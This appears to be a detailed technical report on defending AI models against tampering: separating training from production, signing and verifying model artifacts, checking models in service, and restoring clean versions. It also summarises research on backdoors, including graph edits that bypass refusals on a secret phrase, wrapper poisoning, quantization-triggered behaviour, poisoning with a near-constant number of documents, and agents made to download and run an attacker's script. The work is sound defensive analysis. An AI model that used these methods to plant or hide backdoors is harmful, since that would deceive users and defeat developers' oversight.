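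When teams promote code to production instead of model weights, reviewers can check what is being promoted, because they can read changes to a training script but not to weights. No checkpoint from development reaches users, so nobody can give them a tampered model by swapping a checkpoint in development.

Retraining inside production also creates a regulatory problem, because it brings non-public training data into production and the UK government wants that data only in training and development environments. A developer could reasonably argue that the retraining pipeline is a training environment separate from the live servers. But the developer would still have to hand the new model off from the pipeline to those servers, though the hand-off would be shorter.

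ISO/IEC also advises keeping compilers and other development tools out of reach of production systems that don't need them. A retraining pipeline needs many such tools, and an attacker might exploit any of them.

Large models are probably too expensive to retrain in production. Olmo 3's 56-day training run used roughly 57,000 processor-days, and repeating it in production would double that. The second model would also differ from the first, so the developer would have to repeat the evaluations. A fraud-detection model that trains in an hour is easy to retrain. As a compromise, a developer could accept a finished base model from the training environment and promote the code for a short fine-tuning stage to production.

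### A tampered dataset and a stolen login

Suppose a vendor delivers a labelled dataset containing a few hundred poisoned examples, and the developer's filter misses them. A model trained on the dataset learns the backdoor. If the developer promotes trained models to production and the evaluators don't try the trigger, managers approve the release and the servers load the backdoored model. After the vendor's delivery, nobody has to break a rule or misuse an account for this to happen.

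Promoting code gives much the same result. The production pipeline trains on the same dataset, so the resulting model has the same backdoor. It may even be slightly worse, because data scientists who work with synthetic examples never see the real ones and have no chance to notice anything odd in them. Promoting code helps only if the attacker poisoned the development copy of the data and production obtains its data independently. If production synchronises its data from development every night, that protection lasts only until the next update.

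Suppose a thief steals an engineer's login, which can change training code and checkpoints but has no rights in production. Under model promotion, a checkpoint swapped after approval doesn't reach users, because the registry already holds the clean version. But if the thief swaps the checkpoint before evaluation, the evaluators test the tampered model. It may well pass, and the company would then move it into production itself.

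Under code promotion, an attacker gains nothing by swapping a checkpoint and has to change the training code instead, where a reviewer might notice. But the change could be as small as a new version number for a library, which a tired reviewer might approve. The altered code would then run inside the production boundary, on the real data, with the pipeline's permissions. Code promotion therefore gives reviewers something they can inspect, but it also makes a mistaken approval more harmful.

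Both designs fail if the stolen login has more permissions than it should. Write access to the registry is enough to bypass the first, and edit access to the production pipeline is enough to bypass the second.

### What frontier developers have committed to

Developers' public commitments tend to concern who can access their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores companies' safety policies, quotes one developer's plan for "internal compartmentalization". The developer promises strong access controls and authentication to limit unauthorised access to training environments, code and weights. It bases these measures on RAND's recommendations for securing model weights.

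The commitment takes effect only if and when the company sees evidence that its models are proficient in the dangerous areas it has defined. Waiting makes some sense for protecting against theft, since a weak model is less dangerous if stolen, but it works poorly against tampering. An attacker could plant poisoned data or alter training code before the models become dangerous, and the change might still affect the models that later meet the condition.

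The company could also keep its promise without separating training from production. Strong logins around a single shared environment would limit unauthorised access, but an authorised engineer could still change both training and production. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives this developer 0% for quantitative containment (information security) thresholds. Without a measurable threshold, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company had kept its promise.

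Google's primer gives more detailed engineering advice, including the recommendation to restrict each training job's data. It also suggests that organisations could run evaluations in protected hardware and sign the results to prove that a model passed. But Google wrote the primer for developers and security staff in general, so it is weak evidence of how Google runs its own training clusters.

### What separation costs

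Moving a finished model across a boundary takes little time. At two bytes per weight, the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 is 64 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second link could move in under nine minutes. Constant transfers are harder to support. Training across several sites requires machines to keep exchanging updates, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats the effect of its enclave rules on such training as an open question. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem when it repeatedly sends new weights to the machines that generate answers.

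Duplicated hardware probably costs more than the transfer. A company has to buy enough accelerators to serve its users at the busiest hour, and many of them sit idle at night. Suppose it has 1,000 accelerators in production and uses 600 on average. Strict separation prevents training jobs from using the other 400. The company could reassign whole machines to training each night and wipe them before returning them to production. This recovers some capacity but takes time and adds a step that someone can get wrong.

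Delay can also harm security. Google notes that fixing a security issue in a model may require weeks or months of data gathering and retraining, during which developers may filter inputs and outputs as a stopgap. A slow approval process extends that period. ISO/IEC accepts that exceptional situations may need different handling, with detailed logging and real-time monitoring to catch unauthorised changes. However, an emergency route still bypasses the normal process, and an attacker might create an emergency to use it.

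Much of the remaining burden falls on researchers. NIST recommends giving people only indirect access to weights, and suggests considering a ban on all human access. But the SL5 standard lists research on models' internal workings among the activities that require direct access, and developers may need that research to find backdoors. If getting access officially takes days, some researchers will copy files to a personal machine or share an access token. RAND advises storing weights on secure servers rather than local devices, but developers will find this hard to enforce if the servers are too unpleasant to use.

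There is a reasonable case for accepting less separation. ISO/IEC allows organisations to blur the boundary deliberately, for example by testing a product on a small group of live users. NIST tells organisations to weigh risk, cost and feasibility, and ETSI lets system operators consider the cost of implementing controls. Sotiropoulos suggests that small developers use lightweight containers and automated deployment scripts instead of the heavier arrangements he describes for larger companies.

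A small company with a low-stakes model that it can retrain in an afternoon probably needs no more than this. It is less likely to be enough for a developer whose model serves millions of people and takes months to replace. Even for that developer, a second cluster may be a poor purchase if the hand-off check is weak. Separate logins, separate administrators and a registry that training jobs can't write to cost far less than duplicate accelerators, and they would have stopped the thief who swapped a checkpoint after approval.

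## Checking a model before and after release

If the servers load only the approved model, an attacker who swaps a checkpoint after approval cannot get the replacement to run. Developers use hashes and signatures so that the servers can check whether a model is the approved one.

### Signing one artifact

Suppose a developer has finished a model the size of Olmo 3, which has 32 billion weights. The model's artifact consists of 14 weight files, a tokenizer, a conversation template, a configuration file and a short script that tidies the model's answers.

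A signing program first computes a hash of each file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit hash whether the file holds five gigabytes or one line of text. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash.

The program then writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, recommends one manifest for the whole model, because separate signatures make verification harder and can get out of sync. Giving each file its own hash lets a computer hash several files at once and lets users check only the files they need.

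Next, the developer signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Because the manifest contains all the hashes, this one signature covers every file on the list.

Before a server loads the model, its software should confirm four things:

1. The signer is someone whose signature the company accepts for this purpose.
2. The signature matches the manifest.
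3. The hash of each file, computed afresh, matches the one in the manifest.
4. The folder contains no files that the manifest omits.

Checking who signed a model's manifest is easy to neglect. An attacker can build a tampered model, write an accurate manifest for it and sign the manifest with their own key, and the signature and hashes will match. IBM's instructions for verifying its Granite models therefore have users specify the IBM account that should have signed them.

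Private keys can also leak. The Coalition for Secure AI describes short-lived certificates, such as those from the Sigstore project, as an emerging remedy. A stolen key is little use once its certificate expires, though someone who steals the developer's login may be able to get a new certificate.

### The OpenSSF format and its users

Google, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and other organisations have worked through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) on a common way to sign models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced a free library and command-line tool for signing models of any size or format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) described the signature format, which can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets as one unit. The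 signature is in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage their models.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF also describes a prototype on Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. Automatic signing helps because authors often skip a step that takes effort. However, all of these announcements come from publishers, and signatures protect only the users who check them.

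Many models still have no signature. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish a model's origin before testing its behavior, and to record an unsigned model as an open risk. The article mentions BadEngram, an attack that planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Comparing the model with the original publisher's manifest would expose even a change that small, as long as the attacker made it after the publisher signed.

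### What happened before the signature

Google (2025) presents signing as a way for users to verify that an application runs exactly the model its developers created. This works only if the developers sign the model when they create it. Suppose training ends on Monday, evaluators test the model on Tuesday, and an engineer uploads and signs it on Thursday. If an insider alters the file on Wednesday, the altered file will have a valid signature.

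The Coalition for Secure AI raises this problem and recommends making one signed claim at the end of training and another at publication. Software can then compare the hashes in the two claims and detect Wednesday's change as a mismatch. An early signature also covers the upload, which security researchers intercepted on Google's Vertex AI platform.

Signing earlier shortens the unprotected period, but a model signed as early as possible will still contain any backdoor it learned from poisoned data. The coalition accepts that signing doesn't guarantee a model's robustness, which depends on the training process and data.

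### Records of how the developer made the model

The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. For the example artifact, an integrity claim would give the hashes of the files. A provenance claim would identify the training run, its code and its datasets. A property claim would state a fact about the model, such as its score on a safety test. Readers accept each claim because they trust its signer, and can stop trusting that signer if a claim turns out to be false.

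A developer who tampers with a training run can also sign a false provenance record. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by having the training platform write the record. Users submit a dataset, a base model and settings through a restricted interface, and can't run their own code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, records the software environment, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the record. Anyone with the platform's public key can verify the record and compare its hashes with the files in storage.

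The record took very little time to produce. On one computer with a consumer graphics card, Vandendriessche and colleagues trained models for between 5 and 100 passes through the data, which took 13 to 231 seconds on average. Generating the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds throughout, so its share of the total time fell from about 3% to under 0.2% as training got longer. Longer training doesn't make the files bigger, though, so these timings don't show how the time to generate the record grows with the size of the model. The team's tests with larger models and datasets measured the record's storage needs, which remained small.

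The loss of flexibility is a bigger obstacle. AIBoMGen is a proof of concept that runs only pre-approved TensorFlow workflows for classification and regression. Vandendriessche and colleagues explain that users who could run arbitrary code might falsify the record. But engineers at a frontier developer write new training code all the time, and a platform that forbade this would be close to useless to them. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that protected hardware could eventually let users run more of their own code.

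They also concede that a poisoned dataset in a valid format would pass their checks, and that an attacker who obtained the platform's signing key could forge records. The record would still help after someone discovered the poisoning, because investigators could use the dataset's hash, like the labels in Biba's audit policy, to find the models trained on it.

### Approval by more than one person

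A manifest gives approvers something exact to approve. Several people can sign the same manifest, and servers can refuse any model that has too few valid signatures. The right number of required signatures depends on how a company weighs the risk of stolen keys against the risk of absent staff. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three release managers, each with a 2% chance that their key has been stolen and a 90% chance of being available on a given day.

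| Signatures required | Chance that a thief holds enough keys | Chance that enough managers are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 5.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0008% | 72.9% |

Requiring two of the three managers' keys looks reasonable here because it cuts the risk of theft by a factor of about 50 and rarely delays a release. The benefit would largely disappear if one administrator controlled the laptops where all three managers keep their keys.

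The managers also need to know what they are signing. A tampered release tool could display the hash of the clean model and submit the manifest of a different model for signature. Each manager should therefore compute the hashes on a separate machine. They can divide the remaining work, with one comparing the manifest to the version that evaluators tested and another checking the provenance record.

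Outside organisations may need to sign as well. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that when a model has passed through a data supplier, a base-model developer and a company that fine-tuned it, a single signature makes it hard to establish who was responsible. They worry that checking many signatures will slow deployment. But if everyone signs the same manifest, a server has to hash the large files only once, and each extra signature takes almost no time to check. Delays are more likely if each organisation signs a different version of the model.

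### Why training has no reference hash

All these checks compare a file with a reference. A model still in training has no reference, because the only way to learn the next checkpoint's hash is to do the training.

Repeating the training often doesn't help, because computers round the results of their arithmetic. Rounding can make a sum depend on how the additions are ordered and grouped. In single precision, a common number format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, but adding 2 gives 16,777,218. When a thousand processors combine their results, small differences in timing can change the order of the additions. The discrepancies are tiny at first but can grow over later steps, and even one different digit produces a different hash.

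Developers can hash each checkpoint when the training program writes it and check the hash whenever a program reads the file back. If an intruder replaces a checkpoint in storage and the run later restarts from it, the hashes won't match. This check can't show whether the training program wrote the right weights originally.

Reproducible training would fill that gap. An auditor could take Monday's checkpoint, repeat a day of training with the recorded code and data on separately installed software, and compare the result with Tuesday's checkpoint. For a 56-day run, repeating one randomly chosen day would use about 1.8% of the original computing. If only one day had been tampered with, the audit would have the same 1.8% chance of including it. Repeating five days would raise both figures to about 9%.

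These odds are poor against an attacker who intervenes once, but much better against a compromised library that alters every day's work, since repeating any one day would expose it. Repeating the work would not reveal poisoned data in either case. Spoczynski and Melara list random processes, dependence on datasets and hardware-specific optimisation among the things that make a training pipeline hard to reproduce, so even this partial check is some way from practical for large models.

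### Attacks on the computation graph

A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest, and a developer who thinks of the model as just its weights may leave out equally important files. One of these is the computation graph, which lists the operations a server performs on the weights and the user's text. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in this graph without retraining the model or changing its weights.

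Schulz and colleagues based their attack on the discovery that a particular direction in a model's internal activity largely determines whether it refuses a request. They measured this direction in two small language models, then added operations to each model's graph that shift its activity away from refusal when the prompt contains a secret phrase. They disguised the conditional step as ordinary arithmetic.

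On harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 mini and from 0% to 70% for Llama 3.2 3B. Response time increased by only 1.2%, or about 5 milliseconds on a 400-millisecond response. Without the phrase, the models' answers looked the same as before.

Schulz and colleagues describe traditional model checksums as ineffective against this attack. This is true of a checksum computed from the weights alone, but a hash of the complete exported model file would change, because the attack alters that file. In line with this, they recommend signing the whole graph, maintaining a public registry of graph hashes for trusted releases, and regularly comparing deployed graphs with stored copies. Graphs are also easier to review than weights, because a reviewer can see which operations someone has added, even if their purpose is unclear.

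An attacker who controls the conversion tool could edit the graph before anyone signs it. To detect this, a developer could have two separately administered machines convert the same signed checkpoint and compare the results. With the tool's version and settings fixed, conversion is usually far easier to repeat exactly than training. The comparison won't reveal the edit if both machines have installed the same compromised tool.

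### Attacks on templates and wrappers

Most applications wrap the model in a script that builds the prompt and edits the answer before the user sees it. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, split a hidden instruction between this wrapper and its configuration file. The wrapper contains an innocent-looking marker, and the configuration file contains cryptographic values. The wrapper alters the model's answer only when the marker matches those values. A scanner that examines one file at a time therefore finds little.

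Arif and colleagues ran the attack on 15 models, with a harmless banner as the main alteration. Across the five models in their main comparison, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases. One of the five was GPT-5.4-mini, a closed model. The attack works on closed models because it targets the application around the model and doesn't need access to the weights. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably not detect it. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive reviews from negative ones, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.8%.

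Arif and colleagues tried scanning the configuration, scanning the wrapper, filtering suspicious text, and signing everything except the wrapper and configuration. The attack still succeeded 68% to 82% of the time. Partial signing lowered the success rate to 75% to 82%, which is odd, since signing files that the attack doesn't touch should make no difference. Arif and colleagues attribute results below 100% to the way outputs are displayed, parsed and filtered, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much each defence contributes.

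Arif and colleagues conclude that signing the full bundle would necessarily block the attack, but this holds only if users check that the signature is the original publisher's. Their attacker downloads a legitimate model, changes the wrapper and uploads the bundle again. The change alters the bundle's hash, so the original signature would fail. However, the attacker could replace it with a new one, and a user who accepts any valid signature would still load the tampered bundle.

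The attack is also limited in practice because it needs a secret key on the machine that runs the wrapper, and the attacker must have some way to put it there. A simpler malicious wrapper wouldn't need the key but would be easier for a scanner to find.

For applications already in use, Arif and colleagues propose a filter that compares the running wrapper with a trusted hash and blocks it if they differ. The filter ignores changes in spacing, so harmless reformatting doesn't shut down the service. It also records which wrapper ran, which would help investigators. But it needs a clean copy of the wrapper, which open-source deployments don't always have.

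### Backdoors that appear after conversion

A developer can sign every file correctly and still release a model whose behaviour changes when it is quantized. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. If the allowed values are 0 and 0.5, a weight of 0.24 becomes 0 and a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.5. Two models that are nearly identical before rounding can therefore differ considerably afterwards.

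An attacker who controls training can look for weights that behave well at full precision but badly once rounded, as in the research that Batzolis and colleagues cite. The signature on the original checkpoint would still be valid.

Compilation gives attackers a similar opportunity. A compiler turns the computation graph into instructions for a particular chip, and may regroup additions to make them faster. This introduces the same small rounding differences that make training hard to repeat. They are normally harmless, but an attacker could in principle prepare a model so that they trigger a hidden behaviour. Doing the conversion on two machines wouldn't help against either attack, because both would produce the same bad model.

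Conversion also changes models by accident. Schulz and colleagues cite tests of the ONNX Optimizer, a tool for speeding up exported models, on more than 500 models. About 9% of the optimisations caused crashes or invalid models, and nearly 30% of the classification networks changed in accuracy. In the paper that Help Net Security covers, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compressing a model can weaken its safety protections without affecting its performance on tasks. A change in behaviour after conversion is therefore poor evidence of an attack, but evaluators should still test the converted model.

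If the hidden behaviour appears in every conversation after quantization, testing the quantized model again has a good chance of finding it, but will probably miss it if the behaviour also needs a secret phrase to trigger it.

### What to sign and when to test again

These attacks suggest a simple rule for the manifest: if changing a file could change what users see, the developer should sign it.

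| Part of the artifact | What an unauthorised change could do |
|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | Change any behaviour or plant a backdoor |
| Computation graph and model code | Add operations that respond to a secret phrase |
| Tokenizer | Make the model process different text from what the user typed |
| Conversation template | Add an instruction to every exchange |
| Wrapper and its configuration | Rewrite answers after the model has produced them |
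| Generation settings | Change how the model chooses its words |
| Container image and libraries | Alter any of the other parts as they load |

Some of these files change far more often than others. A company may edit its template every week and its weights twice a year. If each edit requires the full release process, staff will look for ways around it. The company could instead put the template in a smaller manifest with a quicker approval process, and include the hash of the matching model in that manifest. Servers would then accept only approved combinations of template and model.

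The Coalition for Secure AI calls for signing a model again after fine-tuning, quantization or any other change to it. Developers should also re-evaluate the model after each change, as thoroughly as the change warrants.

| Step | Signature | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Training ends | The training system signs the checkpoint | Full tests |
| Fine-tuning or merging | New signature | Full tests |
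| Quantization | New signature | Full safety tests on the quantized model |
| Conversion or compilation | New signature | Comparison with the earlier version, then safety tests on the intended hardware |
| New template, wrapper or settings | New signature on the smaller manifest | Tests of the complete application |
| Copying to the registry | Check of the existing signature, plus a signed publication claim | None if every hash matches |

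The last evaluation before release matters most, because it is the only one that covers the files the servers will load. Evaluators should therefore sign a report that includes the hash of the model they tested. If that hash belongs to the full-precision checkpoint and the registry contains a quantized version, the release software can reject the model automatically.

### Checking models already in service

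Checking a model's signature when it loads still leaves a gap before the model is used. A server usually computes the hashes on its main processor and then copies the weights to an accelerator. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs warn that an attacker with access to the accelerator's memory could change the model after the check. They propose computing the hashes on the accelerator instead.

Their design also divides the model into pieces and combines the pieces' hashes in a tree. If fine-tuning changes only one piece, the computer has to recompute only that piece's hash and those above it. The plan to have hardware prove that the check ran correctly depends on a future Intel technology. Their example PyTorch code hashes the model file and then reads it from disk again to load it, so the file could change between the two reads, which is the kind of gap they want to close.

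Speed is the other reason for using accelerators. Spoczynski and Melara say that hashing a 100-gigabyte model can take several minutes on an ordinary processor and that their method cuts this to seconds. This speedup is better treated as an estimate than a measurement. The figure of several minutes is also uncertain, because elsewhere they give a time of 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, which is only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes.

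Gan and Ghodsi's *Sentry* (2025) tested a similar approach using accelerators, which sped up the time-critical phases of checking models by up to 269 times and of checking datasets by up to 180 times. These are best cases for part of the process, and reading the file from storage may take longer than hashing it.

Operators can repeat the check while the model is in service. One of Spoczynski and Melara's examples does so every 30 seconds. Hashing the 64-gigabyte example takes 23 to 46 seconds at the ordinary processor speeds implied by their 50-to-100-hour estimate, so a server on that schedule would be checking almost constantly. Hourly checks are more practical. With hourly checks, if an intruder replaces the file at a random moment, users get the tampered model for half an hour on average before the next check begins.

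Where the check runs matters more than a difference of a few minutes in when it runs. An intruder who controls a server can make it report the expected hash whatever file it has loaded, so a separate machine should read the file and compare it with a reference that the server can't edit. The checks should also run at unpredictable times, since an intruder who knows the schedule could put the clean file back just before each one. Even a well-run check of the file will miss tampering in the server's memory.

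### Restoring a clean version

When a check fails, the operator can take the server out of service, save the tampered file for investigators and reload the approved model from the registry. But developers may delete old versions to save space, and tampering can remain after those versions are gone.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 56 days and deletes each saved version after 30 days. On day 10 an intruder swaps a checkpoint, and staff discover this on day 100. The oldest surviving version dates from day 70, two weeks after training ended, so every surviving version descends from the swapped checkpoint. The log still contains the hashes of the deleted versions, which staff can use to find out when the swap happened but not to rebuild the model.

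Keeping one checkpoint a week for longer would have preserved a clean copy from day 7. How much this helps depends on when the tampering began:

| Tampering, found 90 days later | Clean copy if everything expires after 30 days | Clean copy with weekly checkpoints and releases kept | Training to repeat with that copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint swapped on day 10 | None | Day 7 | 49 days |
| Checkpoint swapped on day 50 | None | Day 49 | 7 days |
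| Served file replaced on release day | None | The signed release | None |

The weekly copy saves only one week of training for the swap on day 10, but seven weeks for the swap on day 50. In both cases, the developer would also have to repeat post-training and evaluation. A checkpoint that can resume training must also include the training program's internal state, which might bring it to 400 gigabytes for a model of this size. Eight weekly copies would take up 3.2 terabytes, and storing them would cost little compared with running 1,024 processors for seven weeks.

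The loss in the last row of the table is the easiest to avoid. The signed release takes up 64 gigabytes, and a company that exempts releases from automatic deletion can reload a clean one the same day.

Before resuming training, the developer has to remove whatever caused the problem. Poisoning is harder to date than a swap because it may not leave a mismatched hash, but the provenance record can show when a suspect dataset first entered training. The developer also needs to add the tampered release's hash to a blocklist, because the release has a valid signature and servers would otherwise accept it if someone loaded it again.

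Ninety days may be too short a time to keep checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a backdoored coding agent that its developer discovers nine months after release. Even keeping checkpoints for nine months wouldn't be enough in that case, because the poisoned data entered the model before release. It would be safer to keep the weekly checkpoints for as long as the model is in service and for some time afterwards. Restoring the model still wouldn't repair the software it had written. In their scenario, companies have to treat every system updated during those nine months as compromised, because they can't tell safe code from poisoned code. Companies that had recorded which model version wrote each change would at least know where to start looking.

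## Experiments with tampering introduced during training

A developer can follow every rule for signing and approval and still release a model that somebody tampered with during training. Researchers have studied this problem by tampering with models during training themselves and then testing how the models behaved.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned or on the number of poisoned documents. Earlier work assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, large models would be hard to poison. At 0.1%, for example, an attacker would need to poison 100 billion tokens in a corpus of 100 trillion.

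The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They randomly scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

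The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The team measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output (roughly, how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, even though they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

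Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. In this second setting, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

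The main experiment used a behaviour that is easy to measure but not very useful to an attacker. It also stopped at the end of pretraining, and developers usually train a model further before releasing it to users. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data. The figure of 250 is therefore good evidence about planting a simple backdoor in an unfinished model, but weaker evidence about whether the backdoor would remain in a released one.

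### What a data filter would have to catch

Banerjee and Aarne used this result to estimate that a filter catching 99.9% of poisoned text would force an attacker to plant 287 million tokens. If n poisoned tokens must survive and the filter removes a share c of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant n / (1 − c) tokens. They based n on 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, and the estimate depends heavily on c.

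| Poisoned text the filter removes | Documents to plant | Tokens to plant | Share of a 100-trillion-token corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,000 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.00029% |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 2.9 billion | 0.0029% |

Souly and colleagues give a higher average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document. That would raise the 287 million tokens to 420 million, which hardly changes the conclusion.

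Two other assumptions matter more, namely that the calculation can be extrapolated from 13 billion weights to 5 trillion and that the filter never discards clean text. A filter that wrongly removed 1% of the corpus would discard a trillion clean tokens, and Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that realistic filters would hurt the model's abilities in this way.

Dividing by (1 − c) also assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch every document. Real filters detect patterns, so 250 documents are enough if an attacker finds a style of writing that the filter always misses. If all 250,000 documents share a pattern that the filter detects, none may get through.

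The tiny percentages in the table also understate the attacker's effort. Someone would have to publish 250,000 pages where a crawler will find them, and make them different enough that they aren't removed as duplicates. A state could probably manage this, but it is a much larger job than posting 250. The percentages are more useful for showing why spot checks fail. If poisoned documents are about as long as the others, an inspector who read 10,000 random documents from the unfiltered data would have about a 3% chance of seeing even one poisoned document.

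Separate accounts and networks would not change any number in the table, because this attacker only needs to publish text that the developer collects.

### Whether later training removes the backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that post-training does not reliably erase backdoors, so developers can't count on it to remove backdoors they haven't found. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that ordinary safety training left them in place. Souly and colleagues note that these backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but that Hubinger's team had not planted them during pretraining. An attacker copying the method would need access to post-training, which usually means being an insider. Banerjee and Aarne consider this method somewhat easier to detect, because the trigger appears in plain text in the training data.

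Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the harder case, in which an outsider can poison only the pretraining data. They trained three models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned in the main tests. They then post-trained each model to act as an agent that types commands into a terminal, using only clean data and the same stages as Olmo 3's post-training.

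The backdoor made the agent issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so the attack can change after release while the model's weights, and therefore its hash, stay the same.

The team tried two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", the name of an AI company, which could turn up naturally on that company's machines. The team also wrote the poisoned documents in two styles. Some contained a conversation in which the trigger appeared and the assistant replied with the command. Others stated the connection between the trigger and the command in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix.

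The prose worked much better than the acted-out conversations. After training on the prose, the 4-billion-weight model produced the command on 92.7% of prompts with the path trigger, against 3.2% after training on the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a supposed fact from the prose, which clean post-training never corrects, whereas it learns a habit from the conversations, which later conversations overwrite. The prose is also harder to filter because it contains no chat formatting to search for.

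| Model size | Path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are all for prose poison, measured after all of post-training. The team gave each prompt to the agent 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once, so the 92.7% doesn't mean that the agent obeyed the trigger nine times in ten. An average success rate of about 8% per attempt could be enough to produce that figure, although the true rate may be much higher. Counting this way makes sense for an attacker who needs only one victim among many users.

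Clean post-training even helped the backdoor appear. Immediately after pretraining, the models rarely issued the command because they hadn't yet learned the format agents use, so a developer who tested only that checkpoint would have been falsely reassured. In the largest model, the path trigger's success rate was 92.0% after training on example answers, 91.3% after training on preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

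Tests of the finished agent would not have helped much either, unless they included the trigger. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they scored close to unpoisoned models on ordinary tasks.

However, a weakness of the path trigger is that testers may come across it by accident, because it occurs naturally. If ten of an evaluator's test tasks contain such a path, and each has an 8% chance of producing the command, the chance that the command appears at least once is about 56%. Somebody would still have to read the logs and ask why the agent had contacted an unfamiliar address.

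The experiment also used far more poisoned documents than the 250 in the earlier one, since the 0.1% rate corresponds to about 500,000. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, but with 50,000 it did so on only 0.8%. Hu and colleagues attribute this reversal to noise, since they trained only one model at each rate. Those runs with fewer documents used the weaker rare-string trigger, so they don't show how few documents the path trigger needs.

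If an attacker needed 500,000 planted documents to survive a filter that removes 99.9% of them, they would have to plant 500 million. But the attack became stronger with model size in every configuration, so an attacker might need far fewer for a frontier model. The experiment covers models of up to 4 billion weights, and both extrapolations are uncertain.

A trigger made from a developer's name matters for separation because it is most likely to occur on that developer's machines. If the developer's engineers use the released agent to work on training code, the agent could run the attacker's script inside the training environment. Tampering that began in public text would then have passed through the hand-off and returned to training with an engineer's permissions. Hu and colleagues didn't test this scenario, but it is a good reason for developers to give narrow permissions even to coding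 agents they built themselves.

The timing of an attack may also affect whether it survives. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) reports tests in which an attacker added a backdoor to a Llama model with one billion weights during post-training, either a little at a time or all at once at the start. A final round of safety training erased the all-at-once backdoor, but the gradual one still worked on more than 60% of unsafe prompts. This result comes from one small model, but it suggests that cutting an intruder's access short could help even if the intruder has already changed something.

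### Malicious software underneath the training program

Poisoned data is normally diluted by a great deal of clean data. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) showed in *(A)iSpy* that an attacker who also controls software inside the training environment can remove that disadvantage. Their attack sits in the runtime, the layer that runs a model's calculations on particular hardware. Runtimes accept extensions from outside suppliers because no single runtime can support every chip. For speed, these extensions often read and write the model's numbers directly in memory.

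In the threat model, the developer installs a malicious extension that looks like a tool for faster training. The training script, the original model and the rest of the software have not been tampered with. The extension runs with ordinary user permissions and avoids suspicious actions such as opening network connections. An accomplice outside the company knows a prearranged secret that is also built into the extension, and can slip a few poisoned examples into the training data.

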